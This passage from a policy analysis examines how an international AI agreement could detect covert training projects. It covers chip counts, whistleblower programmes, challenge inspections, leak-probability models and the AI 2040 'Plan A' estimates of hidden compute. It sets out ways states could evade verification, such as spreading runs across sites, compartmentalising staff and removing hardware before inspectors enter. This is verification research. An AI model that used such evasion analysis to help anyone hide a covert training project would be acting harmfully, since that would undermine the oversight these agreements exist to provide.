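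The main evidence against this view is the thousandfold gap between public training runs over the internet and frontier runs. Memory also limits how small each site can be. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model, and training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes at each site, the memory of 200 H100s. Using more sites also increases the risk of discovery. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of exposure in a year, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 64%.

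Scher and Thiergart are more convincing than the sceptics about sites of a few thousand chips. The public runs are small largely because volunteers and start-ups have few chips, so a verifier can infer little from them about what a state could do with 100,000. Large companies already train across several sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in multiple data centres at once, though it didn't publish the loss in efficiency. The sceptics' case is much stronger for sites of a few dozen chips, because nobody has shown that a frontier model can be trained across sites that small.

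Spreading a run across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. If a chip balance is short by 100,000 chips, the shortfall is the same whether those chips are in one building or 20. If the sites are rented, somebody still has to pay for them, and an audit that adds up all of a developer's leases will reach the same total.

Network traffic is a weaker clue here than with ordinary training. A few hundred megabits per second is unremarkable for a business, and encryption hides the content. Traffic becomes more useful once inspectors have found one site, because connection records may show which other places it regularly exchanges large files with.

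Inspectors could also prevent known sites from joining a scattered run. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, say 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth. Such a group of H100s producing 64,000 words or word parts a second would need only about 2 megabits per second. At that speed, a single 200-gigabyte update would take nine days to send. Compression can make updates much smaller, so inspectors would have to set the limit with a wide margin.

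A scattered project also needs people in more places. If faults were as frequent as in Meta's Llama 3 run, 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day, or two or three at each of 20 sites. Any technician who dealt with them might tell someone what they had seen.

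## Informants, intelligence and inspections of suspect sites

Even if a cluster is too small for satellites to find and missing from every chip register, people still have to order, install and maintain its equipment. According to Baker and colleagues, the people likely to know about an undeclared cluster include researchers, the officials who approved the project, builders, maintenance staff, security guards, suppliers of chips and electricity, and the clerks and lawyers who handle the contracts.

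Baker and colleagues propose using whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence to learn what these people know. They consider each a complete layer of verification, meaning it could in principle expose any large violation on its own. They treat satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a careful state could evade them.

### What each method needs

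Whistleblowers need a safe way to report, which is hard to provide in a state that watches its citizens. Encryption protects a message in transit but doesn't help against a camera behind the desk or spyware on the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore want the restrained party to send relevant employees on regular short visits to an office that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that someone watching the door could not tell who had made a report.

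At the office, employees could read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who helped install 5,000 chips at a site missing from the declaration could then report the omission, even if she had never heard of a violation.

The state chooses whom to send on these visits, so it would presumably keep the staff of an undeclared cluster at home. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list of employees against publications, social media and the usual staffing of such projects. That might reveal a missing researcher, but an electrician on a military base has no publication record. The visits would mostly reach people indirectly connected to the cluster, such as suppliers and former colleagues of its staff.

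Interviews can work even if nobody wants to reveal anything, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety, and think governments could set up both interviews and whistleblower programmes within a year. A legal right to interviews may achieve little, as it did in Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private and take them and their families abroad, but few scientists agreed to private interviews before the invasion four months later. Iraq turned out to have no active programme to hide, so refusing a private interview is weak evidence of guilt.

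National intelligence, which includes spying, intercepting communications and hacking, doesn't need permission from the suspected state. But other governments can't easily check what an intelligence agency tells them. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories to German intelligence, and the United States used his account in its case for the 2003 war. He later admitted making it up.

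Scher and colleagues expect governments to pass intelligence to the technical body in their draft treaty, which would have to protect sources well enough for governments to keep sharing. Countries without strong intelligence agencies would depend on others. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each would have its own reasons to watch closely.

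| Method | What it needs from the restrained state | Main weakness against a secretive state |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programme | Regular private contact with employees | The state can leave the secret staff off the list |
| Interviews | Access to named people, preferably abroad | Frightened or loyal people can refuse or lie |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Other governments may not believe the result |

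### Looking for the research itself

An agreement might restrict AI research as well as large training runs. Scher lists 28 measures for checking compliance with such restrictions, eight of them aimed at covert projects. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective of the eight.

He also concludes that AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Only the chips and data centres have a noticeable physical presence, and research needs fairly few chips. A dozen people testing ideas on a few servers would look like any small software company.

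Scher estimates, however, that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice when some of them change jobs, move house or stop publishing. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin.

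Some of Scher's other measures are ordinary police methods. Investigators could pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as customers looking for unregistered chips, which would make real recruiters and customers harder to trust. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search under warrant could find written evidence. Scher suggests that an international judge appointed with the host country's consent might approve such warrants.

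He would also fund research into lie detection, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing it because governments could abuse it. Current polygraphs are unreliable for screening. Suppose inspectors tested 10,000 researchers, 50 of whom worked on a covert project, with a test that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people. It would flag 40 members of the project and 995 innocent researchers. Scher thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look, but in this example inspectors would have to investigate about 26 people for each project member they caught.

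A covert project may also reveal itself when it tries to use what it has learned, for example if it tests ideas on a small hidden cluster and then wants a large declared one for the final run. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the training code on declared clusters for unpublished methods. They could also test new models for improvements that their declared training doesn't explain. Neither check would catch a project that did everything on its own machines.

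### How long a secret lasts

A simple model gives a feel for how the number of insiders affects a secret. Let p be the chance that one insider reveals the project in a year, N the number of insiders and t the number of years. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent throughout is that number multiplied by itself N × t times, so

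chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

With p = 0.1%, 500 insiders and two years, the chance of exposure is about 63%. Five hundred insiders is a realistic number for a large AI project. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' technical papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. At the same p, the chances of exposure over two years would be 44%, 65% and 92%. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres.

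The weak point is p, the chance that any one insider exposes the secret in a given year, because nobody can measure it directly. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates it from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. The estimates are 0.0004% a year for PRISM and Tuskegee and 0.025% for the FBI. For 500 insiders over two years, they imply a 0.4% to 22% chance of exposure.

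Grimes deliberately chose low values of p. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 employees of the agency as insiders, although far fewer would have known. If 1,000 people knew, p would be 30 times as high, and the 500-person project would have an 11.5% chance of exposure. But his sample contains only secrets that came out, which pushes his estimate of p up.

His formula differs slightly from the one above because it treats the yearly chance of at least one leak as the average number of leaks per year. With p = 0.1%, 500 insiders and two years, it gives 54% instead of 63%, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about p.

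Both versions assume that insiders decide independently. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, states this assumption. In practice, members of a project often share the same employer, patriotism and fear of prison. Suppose half of such teams never leak, while members of the other half each leak at 0.2% a year. The average rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of exposure falls to 43%, because adding insiders to a wholly loyal team makes no difference.

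A covert project would also limit what each person knows. If only 50 of the 500 understood enough to reveal it, the chance of disclosure would fall to about 10%. The visits that Baker and colleagues propose would partly remedy this by letting people who know only a small part of the work compare what they know with the declaration. Baker and colleagues concede that strict separation of tasks and strong loyalty might still defeat the programme.

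Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough for exposure, but his own examples suggest otherwise. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about bad forensic science, and they ignored him. Critics raised ethical questions about Tuskegee in the mid-1960s, several years before the study became a scandal in 1972. If a verifier believed and acted on only one report in four, the chance of exposure in the 500-person example would be 22%.

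| Assumption | Chance of exposure in two years |
|---|---|
| 500 independent insiders, each with p = 0.1% | 63% |
| Half of teams never leak, half leak at 0.2% | 43% |
| One report in four leads to exposure | 22% |
| Only 50 insiders know enough | 10% |
| Only 50 know enough and one report in four leads to exposure | 2.5% |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled covert AI projects in more detail, also remains substantially uncertain about them. It writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that many of its team members had different intuitions.

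### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union ran one of the largest secret weapons programmes in history behind a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. It founded Biopreparat in about 1974, shortly after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such work. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later said it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak.

The Soviet Union hid the true scale of its biological weapons programme from Western governments for about 15 years. They learned of it only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. Ken Alibek left for the United States three years later and described the programme in more detail.

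The exposure model with p = 0.1% fits Biopreparat badly. If it had an average of 10,000 employees and only 1,000 of them understood its purpose, 15 years would give 15,000 insider-years and an expected 15 leaks. The chance of no leak would then be about one in three million. For the secret to have even a 5% chance of lasting 15 years, p could be no higher than about 0.02%. At that rate, the AI project with 500 insiders would have an 18% chance of exposure in two years. If all 10,000 Biopreparat employees had understood its purpose, the same calculation would give the AI project about a 2% chance of exposure.

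Secrets were unusually easy to keep in the Soviet Union, because most people couldn't travel abroad and defectors left relatives behind within reach of the KGB. An employee of an American AI company can resign and call a journalist the same day. The low p from Biopreparat is therefore more relevant to a state project in a closed country than to a company's hidden cluster.

Western governments had received warnings before Pasechnik. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Pasechnik could describe the organisation from the inside, so his account was more convincing than the earlier clues.

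Even after he defected, his claims were hard to prove. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts kept them away from some areas and gave innocent explanations for equipment that could be used to make either vaccines or weapons. A room full of undeclared AI chips would be harder to explain away, but inspectors would still have to get access to it.

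### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that write code and run experiments could reduce the number of people who need to know about a project. If they replaced 400 of the 500 insiders, the chance of exposure over two years would fall from 63% to 18%. If they also finished the work in half the time, it would fall to about 10%. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on rapid AI progress driven by AI research, argues that a company could keep such a project secret even without government protection, partly because AI workforces might make secrecy much easier.

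A project that starts with many people and replaces them later gains less secrecy than a new project that never told them about the work. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) to his original paper covers cases where the number of insiders changes over time. In the corrected formula, the total chance of exposure can only rise, because replacing insiders does not erase the risk already run. Former insiders also remember what they worked on, and some may resent losing their jobs.

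Baker and colleagues point out that some humans would probably remain as leaders and as the staff who build and repair data centres. Scher is more worried, because once AI systems can do all the research, a hidden project needs only compute, and a verifier can no longer look for human experts as well. A few dozen technicians who replace broken parts may not know what their machines are training.

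AI systems could in theory act as informants. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Anyone who wanted to use such a system in secret would first need somebody to remove this behaviour, and that person could report the violation. The measure would do little about models whose weights are already public, since developers trained them without this requirement.

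### Legal protection for people who report

Laws that protect whistleblowers can raise p inside companies, but most have gaps in covering undeclared compute. The European Union has the broadest protection. Its Whistleblower Protection Directive requires confidential reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and the AI Act extends this to reports of AI Act infringements, as *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) explains. The directive also covers contractors and suppliers' employees, who may be the first to notice an unlisted cluster. But the AI Act doesn't forbid large training runs or require a list of clusters, so hiding a cluster would not in itself infringe it.

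California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. A finance clerk who found an unexplained lease would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected law-breaking.

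The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees nationwide. It would protect people who report serious dangers to public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a specific law. This matters for a voluntary pause because a company that secretly resumes training may break its promise without breaking any law.

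Money can also encourage informants to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and, according to Scher, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But rewards also tempt people to invent accusations, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only when investigators can confirm the report independently. Scher also suggests offering asylum to the families of whistleblowers in authoritarian states.

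Legal protection is of limited use to an informant if the employer can guess who talked. The employer might guess if inspectors visit a particular building a week after a particular engineer visited the verifier's office. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* therefore calls for a system in which neither the timing nor the target of an audit reveals that a particular employee filed a report.

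Inspectors could achieve something like this by deciding partly at random whether to visit a site. Suppose they visit each site with a probability of 10% a month when nobody has reported anything, and 20% when somebody has. If the employer initially sees a 5% chance that an employee has reported it, a visit raises that only to 9.5%. But inspectors would leave four out of five reports unanswered in the first month, which might be long enough to finish a training run.

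### Inspecting a suspect site

Informants and inspections complement each other. In the hypothetical search described earlier, satellite images and then utility records narrowed 30,000 buildings to 16 suspects, one of which contained the hidden cluster. If an agreement allowed eight inspections a year, inspectors would have an even chance of finding the cluster in the first year, but a maintenance worker who named the building would let them find it with a single inspection.

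An agreement would have to define what justifies an inspection of a suspect site. Possible triggers include a detailed report from an insider, a delivery of chips that never reached a declared site, and cooling equipment that the building's stated purpose doesn't explain. A low standard of evidence would make it easier for states to harass each other with inspections, but an accuser might have to reveal its spies to meet a high one.

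The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest procedure of this kind. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, and the accused state must allow it. Only the convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection, and Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that this requires a three-quarters majority, or 31 of the council's 41 members. An accused state therefore can't block an inspection with only a few allies on the council, as it could if the council had to approve each one.

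The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, but can delay their entry until 108 hours after that arrival. With 12 hours' notice, the state can therefore have five days before inspectors enter the site. It must record vehicles leaving the site from 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country.

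How much five days would matter depends on what inspectors are looking for. An operator could copy a trillion-parameter model, which takes up about two terabytes, over a 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour, so no realistic deadline could protect that evidence. Hardware takes longer to move. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, which together weigh more than 160 tonnes. An operator with enough lorries could still remove them in a few days, so controlling the exits may matter more than getting in quickly.

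Inside a suspect site, inspectors would look for racks of AI chips and the fast networking that joins them, and compare what they found with the chip register. If the chips had been removed, inspectors would look at what was left. The owner of an empty hall with 10 megawatts of cooling and a matching power supply should be able to say what the hall was for, although its existence is not proof of anything.

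### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

When Scher published his catalogue in June 2026, the Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for nearly three decades and no state had ever used its right to request a challenge inspection, though governments had suspected violations. For years the United States accused Iran of violating the convention but did not ask for an inspection. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026), Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and called for independent investigators to identify those responsible.

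A likely reason is that a failed challenge harms the accuser. Suppose a government is 60% sure that a site is illegal, and inspectors would find the evidence at 70% of illegal sites. The inspectors then have a 58% chance of finding nothing. If they found nothing, the chance that the site was illegal would still be 31%, but the accused state would claim that it had proved its innocence. The accuser would also have revealed part of what it knew and might face a challenge in return.

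AI inspections might carry less risk of this kind, because a large cluster is hard to miss. If inspectors could find 95% of illegal clusters, the same clean result would leave only a 7% chance that the accused was guilty. The accuser would still have a 43% chance of embarrassment, mostly because its suspicion could be wrong.

Governments can also ask the accused state for an explanation, offer technical help or investigate an alleged attack. Trapp, who worked for 13 years at the organisation that carries out the convention's inspections, writes that its methods for dealing with violations worked well until chemical weapons were used in Syria. Disputes over those attacks, and over the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, then divided the organisation's governing bodies. After inspectors submit their report, the Executive Council still has to review it and decide how to respond.

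The unused procedure looks most like a missed opportunity in Syria. After a chemical attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target.

Syria's own list was probably far from complete. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2026), Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been part of its programme. Inspectors began to visit them freely only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, and by early 2026 they thought at least two of the sites they had visited might belong on the list. Nobody knows what a challenge inspection would have found earlier, but the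 right to request one probably deters very little if no state dares to use it.

An AI agreement could make inspections less accusatory by requiring a fixed number every year. Each side would then use its quota routinely, and an inspection that found no violation would not embarrass anyone.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Vaynman and another political scientist, Andrew Coe, argue that states resist inspection because the transparency needed to show that they are complying with an arms control agreement can also show an enemy where to strike. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely allow enough transparency to reassure the other. Coe and Vaynman think this condition often fails, which would explain why arms control is so rare. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases.

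Daley applies the argument to AI. An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings serve its intelligence agencies and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Even dull statistics, such as those in a series of compliance reports, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

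The usual reply is managed access, which lets a state hide what is irrelevant to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may protect sensitive installations, for example by covering equipment, switching off computers or letting inspectors into only a few rooms, which they pick at random. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

Suppose a military base has 50 halls and a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fills five of them. If inspectors chose ten halls at random after they arrived, they would have a 69% chance of opening at least one that held part of the cluster. If a cluster of 2,000 chips filled only one hall, the chance would be 20%. Random access protects most of the base's secrets, but it is much more likely to reveal large clusters than small ones.

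If the state refuses to open a hall, inspectors could examine its power supply from outside. Two thousand AI chips need about 2 megawatts, far more than an archive or a barracks needs. The operator might switch the chips off for the visit, so inspectors would have to check how much power the cables and transformers could carry as well as how much they were carrying.

Managed access is better suited to looking for undeclared clusters than to checking what a declared cluster computes, because inspectors can judge whether a building holds too many AI chips without seeing any code, data or model. Daley wants agreements to go further and let the inspected state verify exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this filterability, and says that its feasibility against a hostile state is conjecture. Filterability also can't limit what the other side works out from its own spies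 and satellites.

The accusing state also has secrets to protect. If it asks to see one particular hall on a base, the host will suspect that someone who knows about that hall has talked. Routine random inspections would give the informant some cover, but the accuser might wait a long time for the hall to be selected by chance. To inspect it sooner, the accuser would have to accept the risk to its informant.

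## How far combined measures can bound concealed training

Together, chip counts, satellite searches, audits, informants and inspections can support a limit on how much compute a party could be hiding and a low probability that it is hiding any, but they can't prove that nobody is training in secret. A verifier has to assess the limit and the probability separately, because it could be almost certain that a party is honest without being able to rule out a million hidden chips, or almost certain that a party is cheating with only a few hundred.

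### How large a hidden project could be

The limit on a covert project's size comes mainly from the chip balance, and it holds whatever the party intends. If 300,000 H100-equivalents are unaccounted for and the count could be wrong by another 100,000, a covert project has at most 400,000. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the compute of the largest training runs of 2025. That limit would do little to reassure a government that fears superintelligence, but it does rule out a covert project as large as a legal industry with tens of millions of chips.

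MIRI, the institute that published the draft treaty banning training above 10^24 FLOP, admits in an essay on covert projects that nobody knows how low a strict agreement could push the limit on concealed training. It guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. In a year, those could perform between 1.3 × 10^26 and 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The upper figure equals about a dozen of the largest training runs of 2025.

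MIRI expects the hidden stock of chips to shrink as they burn out, though it knows of no good estimate of how fast. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, about half the stock would still work after three years. Whether the project was weaker by then would depend on how far research had reduced the compute needed for a given capability. If that requirement fell threefold a year, the surviving chips could do about 14 times as much as the whole stock could at the start. If research restrictions held the yearly fall to a factor of 1.12, the surviving chips could do about 30% less than the whole stock could at the start.

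### How likely it is that one exists

The probability that a party is cheating, given that a search has found nothing, is

P(cheating | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

Here π is the verifier's suspicion before the search, and d is the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found a covert project if there was one.

If 200 of 1,000 parties cheat, π is 20%. A search with d = 90% exposes 180 of the cheaters. The other 20 pass, as do the 800 honest parties, so a party that passes has a 20 in 820 chance of being a cheater, or 2.4%. With d = 50%, 100 cheaters pass and the chance is 100 in 900, or about 11%.

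| Suspicion before the search | After a clean search, d = 50% | After a clean search, d = 90% | d needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% | 96% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 99% |

Two governments can therefore agree on how good an inspectorate is and still disagree about whether to trust its result. The inspectorate could in principle publish an estimate of d and let each government supply its own π. But d would be hard to estimate for AI, because nobody has a set of known covert clusters to test a search on.

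The formula also assumes that honest parties always pass. In practice, any sizable search turns up discrepancies, such as the 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites, and some are never satisfactorily explained. Suppose that 60% of cheats and 15% of honest parties would leave an unexplained discrepancy. Finding one would then raise the estimated probability that a party is cheating from 20% to 50%, which is too high to ignore but wouldn't justify an accusation.

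A single value of d is also misleading because large clusters are easier to find than small ones. The next table divides a 20% suspicion equally among four project sizes and applies a different detection probability to each. All the inputs are invented.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Suspicion before | Detection probability | Suspicion after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
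| 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 3.4% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 70% | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Any of these | 20% | | 10.6% |

The search halves the total probability of cheating but does not make a cluster of 1,000 chips any less likely. Clusters of that size account for a quarter of the total before the search and nearly half afterwards. The most useful finding is that a project with a million chips is now very unlikely, and a verifier who reports only that the chance of cheating has fallen to 10.6% leaves this out. Whether the remaining 10% matters depends on what a project could do with 1,000 or 10,000 chips.

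### Searches that miss together

An undeclared cluster stays hidden only if it escapes every one of several methods used to find it. The search is therefore not limited by its weakest method, whereas a verification regime as a whole is about as strong as its weakest part.

If three methods each miss half of all hidden clusters, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given cluster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. With π = 20%, a clean result from all three lowers the probability of a hidden cluster to 3%. Ten such methods would miss only one cluster in a thousand, provided their misses were all independent.

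But some projects will defeat several methods for the same reason. A state that seizes chips before the register starts and installs them in an old smelter on a military base has spoiled the chip count, the satellite search and the power records with one decision. A state that has recruited someone inside the inspectorate might learn where every team is going next. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a failure like this, which defeats all three methods at once. They now miss with a probability of

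0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.30

and a clean result leaves a suspicion of 7% instead of 3%. More methods with the same weakness would hardly help. Even with a hundred of them, the chance of a miss stays above 20% and the suspicion above 4.8%.

Repeating the search every year has the same limit. Suppose inspectors initially see a 20% chance that a country has a hidden cluster. If each yearly search independently caught half of all hidden clusters, five years of finding nothing would reduce that chance to 0.8%. But if one in five hidden projects has a design that none of the searches can detect, the chance would only fall to 5.3%, and another five years of finding nothing would barely change it.

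Some methods work better together than independence would suggest, because evading one exposes a project to another. Suppose satellites miss a single large site 30% of the time and informants miss it 70% of the time, for a joint miss rate of 21%. Dividing the project among 20 sites might raise the satellites' miss rate to 90%, but if the extra staff cut the informants' miss rate to 30%, the joint rate would rise only to 27%. A verifier should therefore prefer a new method that fails for different reasons over a better version of one it already has. This makes human sources a valuable addition to satellites, despite doubts about how often people talk.

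### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, contains the most detailed public attempt to estimate what a strict agreement would miss. It recommends, but does not predict, Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describe the plan's aim as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development.

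*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. The largest clusters would be hard to hide because of their size and power use. Sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the rest. The technology for monitoring what these data centres compute would take another year or two to develop.

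In a supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates how much compute China could keep out of this system. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan. On those assumptions, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80% interval, so the group sees a one in five chance that the true share lies outside it. American officials might well suspect a project of this size without being able to prove it, since the estimate excludes only unambiguous evidence.

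A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work that appeared a day after the scenario, and gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Other accounts give 500,000, or 1.5% of all chips. These figures are compatible if measured against the scenario's worldwide total of 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

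| Figure | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the supplement's interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the supplement's interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Alexander's figure | 3 million | 1.5% |

Alexander's statement that the two countries could trace 98.5% of chips is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the group's estimates, not the median. According to a reply on the plan's behalf, the median is "before accounting for detection". It is an estimate of what China might divert at the outset, some of which the United States might find later.

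By present standards, 1.5 million H100-equivalents is an enormous amount of compute to leave undetected. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a cluster of 1.5 million could repeat that year's largest training run in about ten days. Under the plan, a hidden project of this size is tolerable because legal developers are expected to have far more compute. Alexander reports that, by the group's calculation, the hidden compute would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster) and give China a decisive advantage.

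A rough calculation suggests that "more than a decade" is a fair central estimate of how long an intelligence explosion would take a covert project, but five years is well within the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so a covert project with 1.5 million has about a 67th as much. If the same relationship holds over that larger gap, the project would be about 26 times slower, with a range of 10 to 44. An explosion that would take six months with all the legal research compute would then take the covert project about 13 years, with a range of 5 to 22.

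### Objections to the estimate

Chip smuggling is a real case to set against the estimate, and the comparison is discouraging. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about as much compute as xAI had at the time. That is roughly 3% of the world's stock, twice the top of Plan A's interval, and even the low end of Epoch's range is about 1.4%. The two figures measure different things, though. The smugglers had several years, faced a small enforcement agency and sold to many private buyers. Under Plan A, both governments would be searching, and many of those buyers would presumably declare their machines. But if Beijing could quietly collect half of the smuggled chips, it would already hold about 1.6% of the 2025 stock.

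The estimate also allows for only one year of preparation. A government that expected an agreement could start earlier, buying chips through intermediaries and fitting out buildings before anyone was looking. The growth of the industry limits how many more chips it could gain this way. If the world's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the stock one year before the deal starts is only 30% of the stock at the start, and the stock two years before is 9%. Early preparation would therefore help more with people, sites and secrecy than with the number of chips. It would become a larger problem if chip production slowed during long negotiations.

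Leaked algorithms are a more serious problem, because the plan depends on holding back algorithmic progress while legal compute grows. It restricts algorithms because good ideas, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. If a leaked method made every hidden chip ten times as productive, the covert project would go about six times faster by the group's own rule, cutting 13 years to little more than two.

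Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagree about how likely such a leak is. One expects that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wants to restrict the sharing of new methods. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute, which a covert project would lack. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic research, but it would also make the research public. A third reader objects that a covert team could apply newly published techniques to models whose weights anyone can download. According to a commenter, a member of the AI Futures Project has since accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation rather than openness.

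Keeping the research secret between the two governments creates another problem. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient method at the same time, and each could then run it on a few hidden machines without the other noticing. The deal would then depend on both being too afraid of the technology to use it.

The group doesn't know whether developers will be able to tell early on that their model weights are safe from theft, or how to limit what a covert project could gain through distillation. It considers its estimate of how compute affects research speed central to judging any compute restriction, and says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now. It also wants closer study of how often similar agreements break down. Its confidence in later years rests partly on lie detectors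 and on ways of auditing AI systems without exposing secrets, neither of which exists in a form governments could rely on.

Starting the deal late would make covert projects more dangerous. If AI systems already do most of the research when the deal begins, a covert project with a stolen copy of one starts with much of the labour it needs. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI systems can fully take over coding. According to the scenario, covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after that.

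### Whether a government would risk it

The suspicion before a search, π, depends on whether a state would want to cheat, as well as on what it could hide. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China gains from signing the deal and running a covert project whatever happens, because the deal slows America down. The reader concludes that the chance of cheating is much higher than 10%. If the detection probability were 90%, raising π from 10% to 50% would increase the suspicion after a search that finds nothing from 1.1% to 9.1%.

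The value of d affects π as well, because a government that expects to get caught has less reason to try. Let G be what a government would gain from a successful covert project and L what it would lose if others found it. Cheating pays on average if (1 − d) × G is greater than d × L, which means that deterrence requires

d > G / (G + L)

If a state's gain from cheating undetected equals its loss from being caught, a detection probability just over 50% is enough to deter it. If the gain is four times the loss, deterrence takes a probability above 80%. A state that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance may think the gain is far larger than any penalty.

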